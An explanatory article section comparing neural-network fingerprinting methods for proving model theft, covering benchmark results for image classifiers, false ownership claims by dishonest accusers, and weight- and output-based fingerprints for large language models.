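Yang and colleagues ran AnaFP and six other methods on the same 120 derived and 120 unrelated models. The base model for CIFAR-10 was a ResNet-18. The rivals included IPGuard and five methods that work in other ways:

- UAP searches for a single perturbation that changes the labels of many pictures at once.
- ADV-TRA follows a path of adversarial examples across several boundaries.
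- MarginFinger trains a network to generate inputs at a controlled distance from the boundary.
- GMFIP also trains a generator, but doesn't rely on adversarial examples.
- AKH uses ordinary pictures that the base model labels wrongly.

The table shows the AUC for each kind of copy on CIFAR-10, and the time each method took to make its fingerprint.

| Method | Pruned | Pruned, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Adversarially trained | Distilled | Pruned, then distilled | Time |
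|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.756 | 0.689 | 33 min |
| ADV-TRA | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.742 | 0.660 | 0.633 | 58 min |
| UAP | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.783 | 0.679 | 0.625 | 4 h 55 min |
| GMFIP | 0.999 | 0.819 | 0.779 | 0.711 | 0.591 | 0.601 | 1 h 15 min |
| AKH | 0.999 | 0.701 | 0.848 | 0.627 | 0.616 | 0.636 | 20 s |
| IPGuard | 0.999 | 0.671 | 0.741 | 0.616 | 0.559 | 0.596 | 1 min |
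| MarginFinger | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.672 | 0.554 | 0.543 | 51 min |

On CIFAR-10, the scores for pruned copies are too close to rank the methods, but on CIFAR-100 they ranged from 0.737 for MarginFinger to 0.963 for AnaFP, with IPGuard at 0.845.

Pruning followed by retraining lowers scores far more than pruning alone. IPGuard's score falls from 0.999 to 0.671 when the copier fine-tunes the network after pruning it, and only AnaFP stays above 0.9. Since heavy pruning usually requires retraining, the results for pruned and fine-tuned copies are a better guide to real disputes. They are probably also closer to the conditions under which Wang and colleagues tested characteristic examples.

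Most of the methods do even worse on copies that have gone through adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist slightly altered pictures. AnaFP still scored 0.983, even though its pool contained no adversarially trained copies. It places its inputs a calculated distance past the boundary. That may put them beyond the small changes the training covers and so explain the score, but the experiment doesn't test this.

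Every method has some trouble detecting distilled copies, with scores between 0.554 and 0.756. At the threshold Yang and colleagues report, IPGuard detected 58% of these copies but also flagged 46% of the unrelated models. On CIFAR-100, UAP had the best score, at only 0.598, and IPGuard scored 0.461, slightly worse than chance.

Across all the CIFAR-10 copies, AnaFP scored 0.957, ADV-TRA 0.878 and IPGuard 0.715. These scores depend heavily on the mix of copies, which included 20 from each of six kinds of change, three of them involving fine-tuning. More distilled copies would have lowered every score, and all seven methods would have looked perfect if the test had used only pruned copies.

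The test setup also somewhat favours AnaFP, because Yang and colleagues designed both the method and the test, and because AnaFP's pool contained fine-tuned and distilled copies, while IPGuard uses no sample copies. But the test models were new, and small differences in tuning would not easily explain AnaFP's large lead on pruned and fine-tuned copies.

### Why distilled copies are harder to recognise

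A pruned copy starts with the base model's weights, and therefore with the same decision boundary. Until further training changes it, the copy tends to behave like the base model, even on inputs unlike any training picture. A distilled copy starts with its own weights and learns only from the base model's answers, usually to ordinary pictures. Its training doesn't directly force it to agree with the base model on an adversarial example or a patterned noise image.

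Some resemblance remains because the base model's answers carry information about it. If the base model gives a picture probabilities of 0.72 for "cat" and 0.27 for "dog", the copy learns that this cat looks rather like a dog. A copy trained only on the label "cat" learns less from the base model and so resembles it less.

Guan and colleagues looked for this resemblance in the relationships between answers. Their method, sample correlation or SAC, sends n pictures to a network and measures how similar each pair of answers is:

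C(i, j) = (answer i · answer j) / (length of answer i × length of answer j).

Each answer is a list of probabilities, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and summing the results. The owner computes this table of similarities for the base model and for the suspect, sums the absolute differences between the two tables, and divides by n². A small result suggests that the suspect is a copy of the base model.

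Suppose the base model answers one picture with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for "cat", "dog" and "ship", and another with (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The similarity between these two answers is 0.80. A distilled copy might answer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), which gives 0.68. An unrelated network that is more certain might answer (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), which gives 0.11. All three networks return "cat" and then "dog", so comparing labels would not distinguish them, but the distilled copy's similarity is much closer to the base model's than the unrelated network's is.

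SAC has two versions. One uses training pictures that the base model and several sample distilled copies all mislabel, and the other uses the pasted pictures described earlier. Ordinary pictures also work fairly well, with an AUC of 1.00 on copies distilled from probabilities and 0.88 on copies distilled from labels.

Comparing answers also helps against adversarial training. Guan and colleagues distilled CIFAR-10 copies from labels and then trained them adversarially. On these copies, IPGuard scored 0.54 and conferrable examples 0.52, both close to chance. SAC scored 1.00 with mislabelled pictures and 0.92 with pasted ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the two versions of SAC scored 0.92 and 0.91, compared with 0.65 for IPGuard and 0.78 for conferrable examples.

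SAC can also recognise a copy retrained for a different set of labels, a change that makes the recorded labels of most fingerprints meaningless. Its main limit is that it works best with probabilities. When a product returns only labels, Guan and colleagues turn each label into an artificial list of probabilities, so the similarity of two answers depends only on whether their labels match. This still gave an AUC of 1.0 on distilled copies. But the AUC fell to 0.0 on copies with every layer retrained for new labels, which means that every copy looked less like the base model than every unrelated network did.

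### The base model's own mistakes

Godinot and colleagues asked whether elaborate fingerprints do better than a very simple baseline, the Anna Karenina heuristic (AKH). It is named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, "All happy families are alike; each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way," because accurate networks give the same correct answers but make different mistakes.

AKH applies the one-picture test described earlier to many pictures that the base model mislabels. It needs no gradients, sample copies or altered pictures.

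To find out what makes a fingerprint work, Godinot and colleagues divide every method into three parts:

- Queries are the inputs that the owner sends. The owner can draw ordinary pictures at random, make adversarial examples, choose pictures that the base model gets wrong, or make many variations of a few pictures.
- The representation is what the owner keeps from the answers. It can be the answers themselves, comparisons within chosen pairs of answers, or comparisons between all of them.
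- Detection is the rule for deciding whether two representations are close enough. It can be a distance with a threshold or a trained classifier.

IPGuard tests a model on adversarial examples and counts the matching answers. SAC uses mislabelled or pasted pictures and compares all the answers with one another. Researchers can swap one part of a method and keep the rest. Godinot and colleagues rebuilt four existing methods and recombined their parts into about 100 new ones. Many of these did worse than the originals, but starting IPGuard's search for adversarial examples from pictures that the base model already got wrong raised its detection rate by 10 percentage points.

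The comparison uses two existing benchmarks. ModelReuse contains classifiers of flowers and dog breeds, and SACBench contains the CIFAR-10 networks from Guan and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of copies that each method detected with 100 queries and a false alarm rate of at most 5%. ModelDiff compares a network's answers to a picture and to an adversarial version of it, and ZestOfLIME uses many variations of each picture. "Transferred" copies are networks that the copier adapted to a new task.

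| Method | Rounded weights | Fine-tuned | Transferred | Pruned | Distilled from probabilities | Distilled from labels | Distilled from labels, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKH | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 78 | 46 | 92 |
| SAC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 81 | 59 | 100 |
| IPGuard | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 64 | 12 | 2 |
| ModelDiff | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 59 | 14 | 16 |
| ZestOfLIME | 100 | 100 | 78 | 86 | 74 | 38 | 29 |
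| Random ordinary pictures | 93 | 100 | 48 | 71 | 46 | 7 | 6 |

SAC detects more distilled copies of all three kinds than AKH does, including 13 points more of those distilled from labels, so Godinot and colleagues are slightly too generous when they say that AKH equals or beats every earlier method. But AKH comes close to SAC with a much simpler procedure, and it detects far more distilled copies than IPGuard and ModelDiff. Those two methods use adversarial examples, which Godinot and colleagues consider more brittle than natural pictures.

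AKH did less well in the later test by Yang and colleagues. Its overall AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.723, barely above IPGuard's 0.715 and well below AnaFP's 0.957. AnaFP and IPGuard both use adversarial examples, so how a method places them matters a great deal, and natural pictures are not always better. On MNIST, AKH did nearly as well as AnaFP on distilled copies, with an AUC of 0.765 against 0.792.

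AKH also has limits that the benchmarks don't show. It needs labelled pictures, and an accurate base model makes few mistakes. A network that is 99.3% accurate on the 10,000 MNIST test digits gets only 70 wrong. Some of those mistakes do little to identify a model, because many good networks will give the same "wrong" answer when a picture is ambiguous or mislabelled.

### What the simple baseline reveals about the benchmarks

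Much of the testing seems to have been too easy, since random ordinary pictures were enough to detect every fine-tuned copy and 93% of copies with rounded weights. Ordinary pictures work when a copy agrees with the base model on nearly everything, because the owner can then set a threshold too high for unrelated networks to reach. Detecting such copies doesn't show that a more elaborate fingerprint is worth the extra effort.

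Godinot and colleagues describe several tasks as solved, including the detection of fine-tuned copies. That result holds for the copies in SACBench, the only fine-tuned copies they tested. Harder fine-tuning by Yang and colleagues reduced AKH to an AUC of 0.848 and IPGuard to 0.741.

SACBench seems especially easy for methods that use the base model's mistakes. For every pair of networks, Godinot and colleagues measured how often the suspect's label differed from the base model's on pictures the base model got wrong. Copies and unrelated models formed fairly distinct groups in SACBench, but in ModelReuse the groups overlapped a lot and the rates varied more within each group. Guan and colleagues introduced SACBench together with SAC, and the benchmark happens to contain the kind of difference that SAC detects well.

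In the table, AKH detected 92% of the copies that were distilled from labels and then adversarially trained, but only 46% of those distilled from labels alone. The mix of benchmarks probably explains this gap too, because adversarial training is very unlikely to make a copy easier to recognise. The adversarially trained copies came only from SACBench, while the others came from both benchmarks, so the lower figure includes the harder flower and dog networks.

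The number of queries can also distort a comparison. ZestOfLIME needs 1,000 to 128,000 queries for its published results, while other methods need about 100. When Godinot and colleagues gave all the methods the same number of queries, most stopped improving after 50 to 100. SAC and ModelDiff sometimes got worse between 100 and 400, perhaps because the extra comparisons made unrelated networks look more alike.

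A fair test of characteristic examples would therefore include AKH, allow every method the same number of queries, and use copies that had been pruned and then fine-tuned for a long time. Adding AKH would take almost no extra work. The CIFAR-10 base model that Wang and colleagues used is 80.5% accurate, so it mislabels about 1,950 of the 10,000 test pictures, nearly twenty times as many as a 100-input fingerprint needs.

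## When the accuser is dishonest

A false alarm rate measured on unrelated models applies only if the owner made the fingerprint as the method prescribes. A dishonest accuser can submit inputs that many separately trained networks answer the same way, then claim other people's models as copies. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that this attack succeeded at realistic thresholds against all six ownership methods tested. A judge therefore has to check both how the accuser made the fingerprint and whether the suspect model matches it.

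### Accuser, suspect and judge

Liu and colleagues describe a dispute in which an accuser, who owns a base model, claims that a suspect's model derives from it, and a judge decides. The accuser's evidence is a set of inputs with recorded labels, plus a commitment, a short code computed from the accuser's name, the base model, the inputs and the labels. The accuser publishes the code with a trusted date. Nobody can work out the model or the inputs from the code, but the judge can later use it to confirm that the accuser hasn't changed them.

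The judge accepts the claim if it passes four checks:

- The base model returns enough of the recorded labels.
- The suspect model also returns enough of them.
- The commitment fits the model, inputs and labels that the accuser now presents.
- The commitment is older than any that the suspect has published.

Most published methods don't require dates, and some don't mention commitments. Liu and colleagues added both to make false claims harder, so the accuser has to fix the inputs before the suspect model exists, without knowing its weights or design. But they assume the accuser has training data of the same kind as the suspect's, so models trained on rare or private data may be safer from false claims.

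The survey covers 16 methods, including IPGuard and conferrable examples, and describes nearly all of them in this form. It doesn't include characteristic examples, but they fit the form too.

### Inputs that match other people's models

A dishonest accuser can run the search for conferrable examples but reward matches on unrelated models instead of penalising them. This produces adversarial pictures that transfer widely. The base model gives them the recorded labels, as it would for an honest fingerprint, so the judge's four checks don't reveal the difference.

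A match counts only if the recorded label is wrong for the picture. This rule stops an accuser from submitting ordinary photographs with their correct labels, which any accurate model would match. Frontier stitching records the correct labels, so it lacks this protection.

Liu and colleagues tested four watermarks, conferrable examples, and dataset inference, which looks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's training data. They used three thresholds. The lenient one is the highest matching rate of unrelated models on an honest fingerprint, and the strict one is the lowest matching rate among fine-tuned copies. The middle one, which they consider the most sensible in practice, averages the matching rates of the two kinds of model.

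The table shows their results for conferrable examples, in per cent. The last three columns give the matching rates of unrelated models on 100 inputs from a dishonest accuser.

| Pictures | Lenient threshold | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Different design and data | Same design, different data | Different design, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 57.5 | 87 | 94.3 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
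| Ten ImageNet classes | 14 | 30 | 46 | 72.6 | 93.7 | 84.6 |
| Faces | 21 | 28.5 | 36 | 68.4 | not tested | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, no unrelated model matched on more than 28% of the honest inputs. But even an unrelated model with a different design and different training data matched on 94.3% of the dishonest inputs, well above the strict threshold that some genuine copies barely reach.

The suspect model for the faces was Rekognition, a commercial Amazon service whose design and training data Liu and colleagues didn't know. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the task has only two labels. Random guessing would match on about half the inputs, which exceeds even the strict threshold, so an accuser only has to find pictures that confuse the service.

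At the middle threshold, false claims succeeded against all six methods on all three image datasets. Liu and colleagues write that at the strict threshold, false claims failed against only one method, a watermark whose strict threshold was 100% on two of the datasets. Their figures show another failure, against the watermark DAWN on CIFAR-10, where a model with a different design and different data matched on 69.3% of the inputs, below the strict threshold of 76%. Strict thresholds also help thieves, because a copier can escape a 100% threshold by changing a single answer.

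The attack takes little compute. For CIFAR-10, training ten unrelated models took about three hours, and making the inputs then took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The accuser doesn't need a good model either. At the middle threshold, an accuser with a 75.0% accurate model could claim an 86.3% accurate one, whichever method the judge used.

### Dishonest settings for an honest method

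With characteristic examples, an accuser could cheat without changing the published algorithm. In the VGG-16 experiment by Wang and colleagues, raising δ to 0.007 made the unrelated VGG-19 match on 98 of 100 filtered inputs, and a judge who saw only those matches would take VGG-19 for a copy. An honest owner would avoid this setting, but it suits an accuser who wants to claim as many models as possible. The accuser could even defend it by pointing out that pruned copies match on every input and that the published AUC is 1.

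The judge therefore has to know δ and the cut-off k, but fixing their values isn't enough. At the best published setting, VGG-19 still matches on 24 of 100 inputs. An accuser could generate 500 inputs at that setting and submit 100 of the roughly 120 that VGG-19 matches. Every input would pass an audit of the method, but the accuser would have selected the set for features that unrelated networks share. To prevent this, the judge also has to control the random starting images and the labels.

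### What a dated registration stops

A dated commitment stops an accuser from fitting the inputs to a particular product. Without a date, the accuser can query the suspect model and adjust the inputs until that model matches and others don't. Testing the inputs on other networks would then show nothing unusual.

Dates also help settle rival claims to the same model. *iSeal* (2025) points out that anyone who has a model's weights can compute a fingerprint from them, so a person who downloaded the model can produce as good a match as the company that trained it. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) handles this by asking claimants to show their fingerprint on the earliest public version of the model. This works for the marks its method trains into a language model, because an earlier version lacks a mark that someone added later. It would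 work less well for an ordinary fingerprint, since one computed from a modified copy may also match the original.

Registration does not stop an accuser who prepares widely transferable inputs in advance, as Liu and colleagues did. It also requires a trusted timestamping service, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

An owner can register a model by publishing only a dated commitment to it. The fingerprint inputs aren't needed until there is a dispute, when the judge must generate or check them. Most owners will never accuse anyone, so they will never have to make a fingerprint.

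### Having the judge make the fingerprint

If the judge generates the fingerprint from the registered base model, the accuser can't choose favourable settings, random starts or inputs. How much work this takes depends on the method. A judge could regenerate IPGuard's inputs for a small network in under a minute, but conferrable examples would require another 36 training runs. For characteristic examples, the judge would have to tune k and δ instead of the accuser.

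Regeneration doesn't work for every ownership method. DAWN marks a model's answers to its customers' queries, which a judge can't recreate. In dataset inference, the accuser can manipulate the training data before the judge is involved.

Another option is verifiable computation, which produces a cryptographic proof that a calculation ran as described, and the judge can check this proof without repeating the calculation. But Liu and colleagues warn that the proof would also have to cover the training of the base model, because an accuser could prepare a model from which even the correct procedure produces transferable inputs. They consider the amount of computation needed to prove the whole training run overwhelming. Such a model could presumably also fool a judge who regenerates the fingerprint from the accuser's weights.

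### Testing the inputs on independent models

The judge can also train independent models and run the submitted inputs on them. This reveals inputs that match almost any model, however the accuser made them. A fingerprint made with a δ of 0.007 would fail this test on VGG-19.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge reject a claim if the test declares all the independent models stolen. A stricter rule would accept a claim only if the suspect model matches on more of the submitted inputs than every independent model does. By the ranking argument used earlier for honest owners, 99 independent models would then limit the chance of a false accusation to 1%, even if the accuser chose the inputs dishonestly. This holds under three conditions:

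- The judge's models resemble the suspect's in task, data and design.
- The accuser fixed the inputs without access to the suspect model or the judge's models.
- The accuser did not choose the suspect for its high matching rate. If an accuser tried 50 unrelated products and accused the one that matched best, the chance of a false accusation would be about one in three.

For CIFAR-10, training 99 models would take about 30 hours at the speed Liu and colleagues report. Szyller notes in the slides *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution* that a judge can spread this time over many disputes by reusing the models. But an accuser who brings repeated claims can learn how the models behave and design inputs that they don't match, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or making each one expensive. For large language models, training even a few independent models may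 cost more than the dispute is worth.

A suspect could also protect its model through adversarial training. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Liu and colleagues, this reduced the matching rate on dishonest inputs from 94.3% to 32.5%, which would still exceed the middle threshold of 29% for one of the watermarks. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as normal training. Innocent developers would have to accept these drawbacks to protect themselves against false claims.

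### A fixed target: FIT-Print

Shao and colleagues argue that false claims are easy to make because most fingerprints don't specify which outputs a model must give. Methods such as SAC and ModelDiff test only whether the suspect model's outputs resemble the base model's. An accuser can therefore use any inputs on which independent models agree, including very easy ones. Shao and colleagues altered pictures to make the base model more confident of the correct label, which made other accurate models more confident too.

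On dog-breed classifiers, this attack reduced ModelDiff's average distance between the base model and unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for genuine copies. It was less successful against ZestOfLIME, where the average distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the copies' 0.095. It barely changed SAC's average distance, which went from 0.080 to 0.078, but SAC could hardly separate unrelated models from copies even before the attack, since the copies averaged 0.079.

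In FIT-Print, the owner registers the 256-bit pattern as a fixed target, along with the base model and the test pictures. A network then no longer counts as a match just because it agrees with the base model on easy pictures. Shao and colleagues propose two ways of turning outputs into bits. FIT-ModelDiff compares a network's output for a picture with its output for a slightly altered version. The bit is 1 if the similarity is at least 0.924, on a scale from 0 to 1, and −1 otherwise. FIT-LIME divides a picture into 256 blocks, hides random selections of them and estimates how each block affects the network's uncertainty. The sign of each block's effect gives one bit.

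The owner fits the pictures to several sample copies as well as the base model. Both versions of FIT-Print recognised all 48 derived models, including 12 pruned copies, 8 distilled ones and 12 that Shao and colleagues had adapted to a new task. The worst copy got 22.7% of its bits wrong, below the limit of 31.6%. The pruning results are little evidence of FIT-Print's advantage, because the copies had lost at most half their weights and IPGuard recognised all of them too. Distilled copies were a harder test, and IPGuard recognised only half of them.

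Shao and colleagues also tested their method against a dishonest accuser by adding independent models to the search, so that those models would produce the target pattern too. The error rates of independent models hardly changed and stayed above the limit.

This is encouraging, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of resistance to false claims. The one-in-a-billion bound described earlier treats each bit from an independent model as a coin flip, which assumes that the accuser's inputs don't transfer. Shao and colleagues expect targeted inputs, which must produce one chosen wrong label, to transfer less than untargeted ones, which can produce any wrong label. Experiments by Liu and colleagues gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, targeted inputs matched 69.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for untargeted inputs. On the ten ImageNet classes, targeted inputs matched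 more often, at 87.6% against 72.6%. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) also conclude that FIT-Print makes false claims harder but doesn't remove the risk.

An accuser could also cheat through the choice of pattern. In FIT-ModelDiff, an unaltered picture has a similarity of 1 with itself on every network, so it always gives a bit of 1. An accuser who registered a pattern of all 1s could submit unaltered pictures and match every classifier. Because the test allows some errors, the same trick would work for any pattern with no more than 80 bits of −1. Shao and colleagues tested a tick, a drawing of a file and a pen, and random noise, but not a uniform pattern. A registry would have to reject patterns with so few −1s or assign the patterns itself. No such registry exists yet, though Shao and colleagues suggest that an intellectual property office or an AI regulator could run one.

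## Fingerprints for large language models

Wang and colleagues motivated characteristic examples with the scenario of a thief who prunes GPT-3 and claims to own the result. An owner's ability to prove such a theft now depends mainly on whether the thief publishes the weights. If the weights are public, the best tests can identify even heavily pruned copies and have so far produced few or no false alarms. If the thief only sells answers through an online service, the tests are much weaker, and most do little better than chance on compressed copies.

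### Text inputs, shared ancestors and open weights

Searching for a fingerprint is slower for a language model than for an image model. The owner of an image model can change a pixel slightly, such as from 0.40 to 0.39, and see whether the loss falls. Text can't be adjusted in such small steps because it is made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Gradients can suggest which tokens to swap, but the owner has to try the swaps to find out whether they help. A language model's answers also vary from one run to the next, and the operator can change them without changing the weights, for example through a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question).

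False matches also have new causes. Because training a large model from scratch is so expensive, many developers start from one of a few public models, and two honest competitors may have started from the same one. Even models with different starting points may have been trained on much of the same text.

Many developers of language models publish their weights, so an owner can often download a suspect model and compare its weights directly with their own. The owner of an image classifier usually has to query the suspect model through a camera or a paid service.

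### White-box and black-box tests

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods and tests eight. White-box methods need the suspect model's weights. They compare the two models' weights, their activations (internal values) on the same text, or their gradients. Black-box methods use only the suspect's answers to prompts. Some compare the general character of the answers, while others check for particular answers to particular prompts, as image fingerprints do.

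Some prompt-based methods closely resemble the image fingerprints. TRAP searches for a string of tokens that makes the base model answer with a chosen number. RoFL starts from an unlikely sequence of tokens, much as a characteristic example starts from random pixels. It records the base model's answer, then adjusts the prompt until variants of the model give the same answer. RAP-SM fits its prompts to known copies, like the methods that use pools of sample models.

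LeaFBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues, contains 149 model instances built from seven public models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights. It covers 13 conditions, including fine-tuning, merging with another model, new system prompts and retrieval of outside documents. Each method compares 13 source models with all 149 instances, for a total of 1,937 comparisons. In the table, "detected" is the percentage of derived models that a method identifies at a false alarm rate of 1%.

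| Method | What it compares | AUC | Detected | AUC, quantised copies | AUC, distilled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PDF | Spread of the weights in each layer | 0.995 | 99.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4 | 0.851 | 0.843 |
| Gradient | Gradients | 0.798 | 37.4 | 0.749 | 0.886 |
| LLMmap | Features of the answers | 0.632 | 25.3 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
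| MET | Distribution of the answers | 0.654 | 35.6 | 0.589 | 0.561 |
| SEF | Average meaning of the answers | 0.581 | 28.2 | 0.534 | 0.516 |
| TRAP | Answers to optimised prompts | 0.712 | 22.7 | 0.743 | 0.567 |

The first four methods are white-box and the last four are black-box. Comparing the weights works best, probably because separately trained models have very different weights even when they respond to a text in similar ways. It is also fast. On four related models, HuRef and PDF took under a minute, while TRAP took about three hours.

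The 1,937 comparisons are far from independent, because the models come from only seven families. The 1% false alarm rate therefore applies to these families and could be higher for others. PDF had an AUC of 1.000 for every source model except the smallest, TinyLlama, where the AUC was 0.877.

LeaFBench has no category for pruned models, and its only compressed copies are quantised or distilled. Weight comparisons score perfectly on the distilled copies, presumably because those students started from the source model's weights. A student trained from random weights inherits nothing to compare, so these scores don't show that a weight comparison can identify its teacher.

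Black-box methods do particularly badly when the source is a raw pre-trained model, which hasn't learned to follow instructions and gives more varied answers. TRAP's AUC ranged from 0.504 to 0.707 for such sources and from 0.776 to 0.889 for instruction-tuned ones. GPT-3 was a raw model in 2020, so a stolen, pruned copy offered only through an online service would have been among the hardest to identify.

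### AWM: undoing the disguise, then comparing weights

In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) test pruned copies directly. They first consider how a copier could disguise the weights without changing the model's answers. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. A copier can reorder the positions in these lists, flip their signs or multiply everything by a constant, as long as later layers compensate. A copier can also rotate the query and key matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens matter for the current one. After such changes, comparing the weights number by number would show little similarity.

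AWM reverses the disguise in four steps:

1. Take the tokens that both vocabularies contain and line up their embeddings.
2. Measure how similar each embedding position in the base model is to each position in the suspect, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, ignoring signs. Then note which pairs have opposite signs.
3. Apply the same reordering and sign flips to the base model's query and key matrices.
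4. Compare these matrices with the suspect's, layer by layer, and average the results.

If pruning has removed whole layers, AWM also searches for the best pairing of layers.

The comparison in the last step uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotation. For each matrix, it builds a table of the similarities between every pair of rows and then compares the two tables:

CKA = (K · L) / (length of K × length of L).

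K and L are the tables after centring, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and summing. Rotation changes the rows but not their similarities. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6. A quarter turn makes them (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), whose dot product is still 0.6. SAC, the image method that compares tables of answer similarities, relies on a similar idea. AWM uses a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity, so unrelated matrices score close to zero.

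To test for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues compared every pair within two groups of ten independent models, one group with about 7 billion weights per model and the other with about 13 billion. Across these 90 unrelated pairs, the average similarity was 0.49% for the smaller models and 0.26% for the larger ones, and no pair exceeded 1.5%. To test derived models, they used 60 pairs in six categories, including pruning. The table shows how AWM and three other methods did on the ten pruned copies.

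| Method | AUC, pruned copies | Pruned copies detected at 1% false alarms | AUC, all 60 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |
| HuRef | 0.866 | 80% | 0.957 |
| PDF | 0.876 | 40% | 0.957 |
| REEF | 0.692 | 0% | 0.778 |

These copies had lost layers or whole groups of weights and were then trained further, which makes this a much harder test than zeroing scattered weights. The hardest case was a Llama model with 1 billion weights, which Meta made by pruning one with 8 billion. Judging from the published scores, its similarity to its parent was only about 4%. The 3-billion-weight version scored about 30%, and most of the others scored above 80%. These two Llama models were the only copies HuRef missed.

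A similarity of 4% is well above the 1.5% of the closest unrelated pair, but none of the unrelated models was as small as the pruned one. An owner should therefore check that small unrelated models score as low as the larger ones. With 90 pairs, a single false alarm would make the rate 1.1%, so "1% false alarms" here means none. If the pairs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 3.3%. It could be higher because the pairs come from only 20 models, some of which belong to the same families.

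Two later methods use a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions and don't change under rotation. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues) computes them from products of attention matrices. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the feed-forward layers and reports that the fingerprint stays stable under pruning and quantisation.

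### REEF: pruned copies match, and so do strangers

*REEF* (2024) checks whether a suspect model was copied from a base model by running 200 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark through both. It then compares the activations in one layer using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity. In a copy, the activations for different questions tend to relate to one another much as they do in the base model, even after the copy's weights have changed.

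Unrelated models may also have similar fingerprints. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, unrelated pairs had an average similarity of 42% or 47%, depending on model size, and nine of the 90 pairs scored above 90%. All nine involved models from the LLaMA and OpenLLaMA series, which have independent origins but similar designs. The scores for six pruned versions of Llama 2 work out at roughly 95%, so the fingerprint survived the pruning almost intact. REEF still detected none of them at a 1% false alarm rate, because one unrelated pair scored higher, at 96.2%.

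Results for REEF vary with the choice of models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 34 models and obtained an AUC of 0.951 or 0.968, depending on which pairs were included. When identifying a model's source, REEF ranked the correct answer first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21.

### How to get a p-value for independent training

AWM's false alarm rate depends on which unrelated models its makers tested. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues avoid this problem in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) by making artificial comparison models from the owner's weights.

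The feed-forward layers of a language model contain thousands of hidden units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. Their order within a layer is arbitrary. If the owner swaps two units in the same layer along with their weights, the model still gives the same answers. The weights start out random and ordinary training treats all the units alike, so training was just as likely to produce the swapped version as the original.

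The owner can shuffle the units of its model 99 times and measure how close the weights of the original and each shuffled version are to the suspect's, position by position. If the suspect is independent, the original has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest, by the ranking argument used earlier with 99 unrelated models, so coming first gives a p-value of 0.01. A copy inherits the order of the units along with the weights, so the original will be much closer to it than any shuffled version. Shuffling a model 99 times also takes almost no compute compared with training 99 unrelated ones.

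A p-value of one in a million would take a million shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also derive a shortcut. They pair each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the best total similarity. For independent models, the pairing is a random shuffle. For a copy, unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order agrees:

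r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units. If five units pair with units 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 4, and r is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. To get a p-value, the test computes

t = r × √((h − 2) / (1 − r²))

and looks up how often chance alone would produce a value that large. With five units, an r of 0.8 gives a p-value of about 0.05. With 10,000 units, an r of only 0.05 gives about 3 in 10 million. Fisher's method then combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

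The guarantee holds if at least one of the two models was trained in a way that treats hidden units alike. The common training algorithms do this, but one that gave each unit a different learning rate according to its position would not. An owner who knows how it trained its own model therefore doesn't have to trust the suspect's developer. A thief can defeat the test by shuffling the copy's units, which makes the copy look independent. The proof therefore protects innocent developers from chance matches but doesn't ensure that the test catches thieves.

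Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. The shortcut gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers started from Llama 2's weights and trained on another 750 billion tokens. Comparing four independent models with Llama 2 gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.88.

### What pruning does to the p-value

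The exact test works only on two models of the same shape. Setting scattered weights to zero preserves the shape, so the p-value stays valid, but removing units or layers changes it. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test for models of different shapes. Each hidden unit in most modern language models has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up". The test pairs the units of the two models once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling the units no longer helps a thief, because it changes both pairings in the same way.

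The second test has no mathematical proof, but on 141 independent pairs its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. On every related pair, they were close to zero. The test also still worked when the researchers replaced single feed-forward layers in a copy with new ones trained from scratch to imitate the old.

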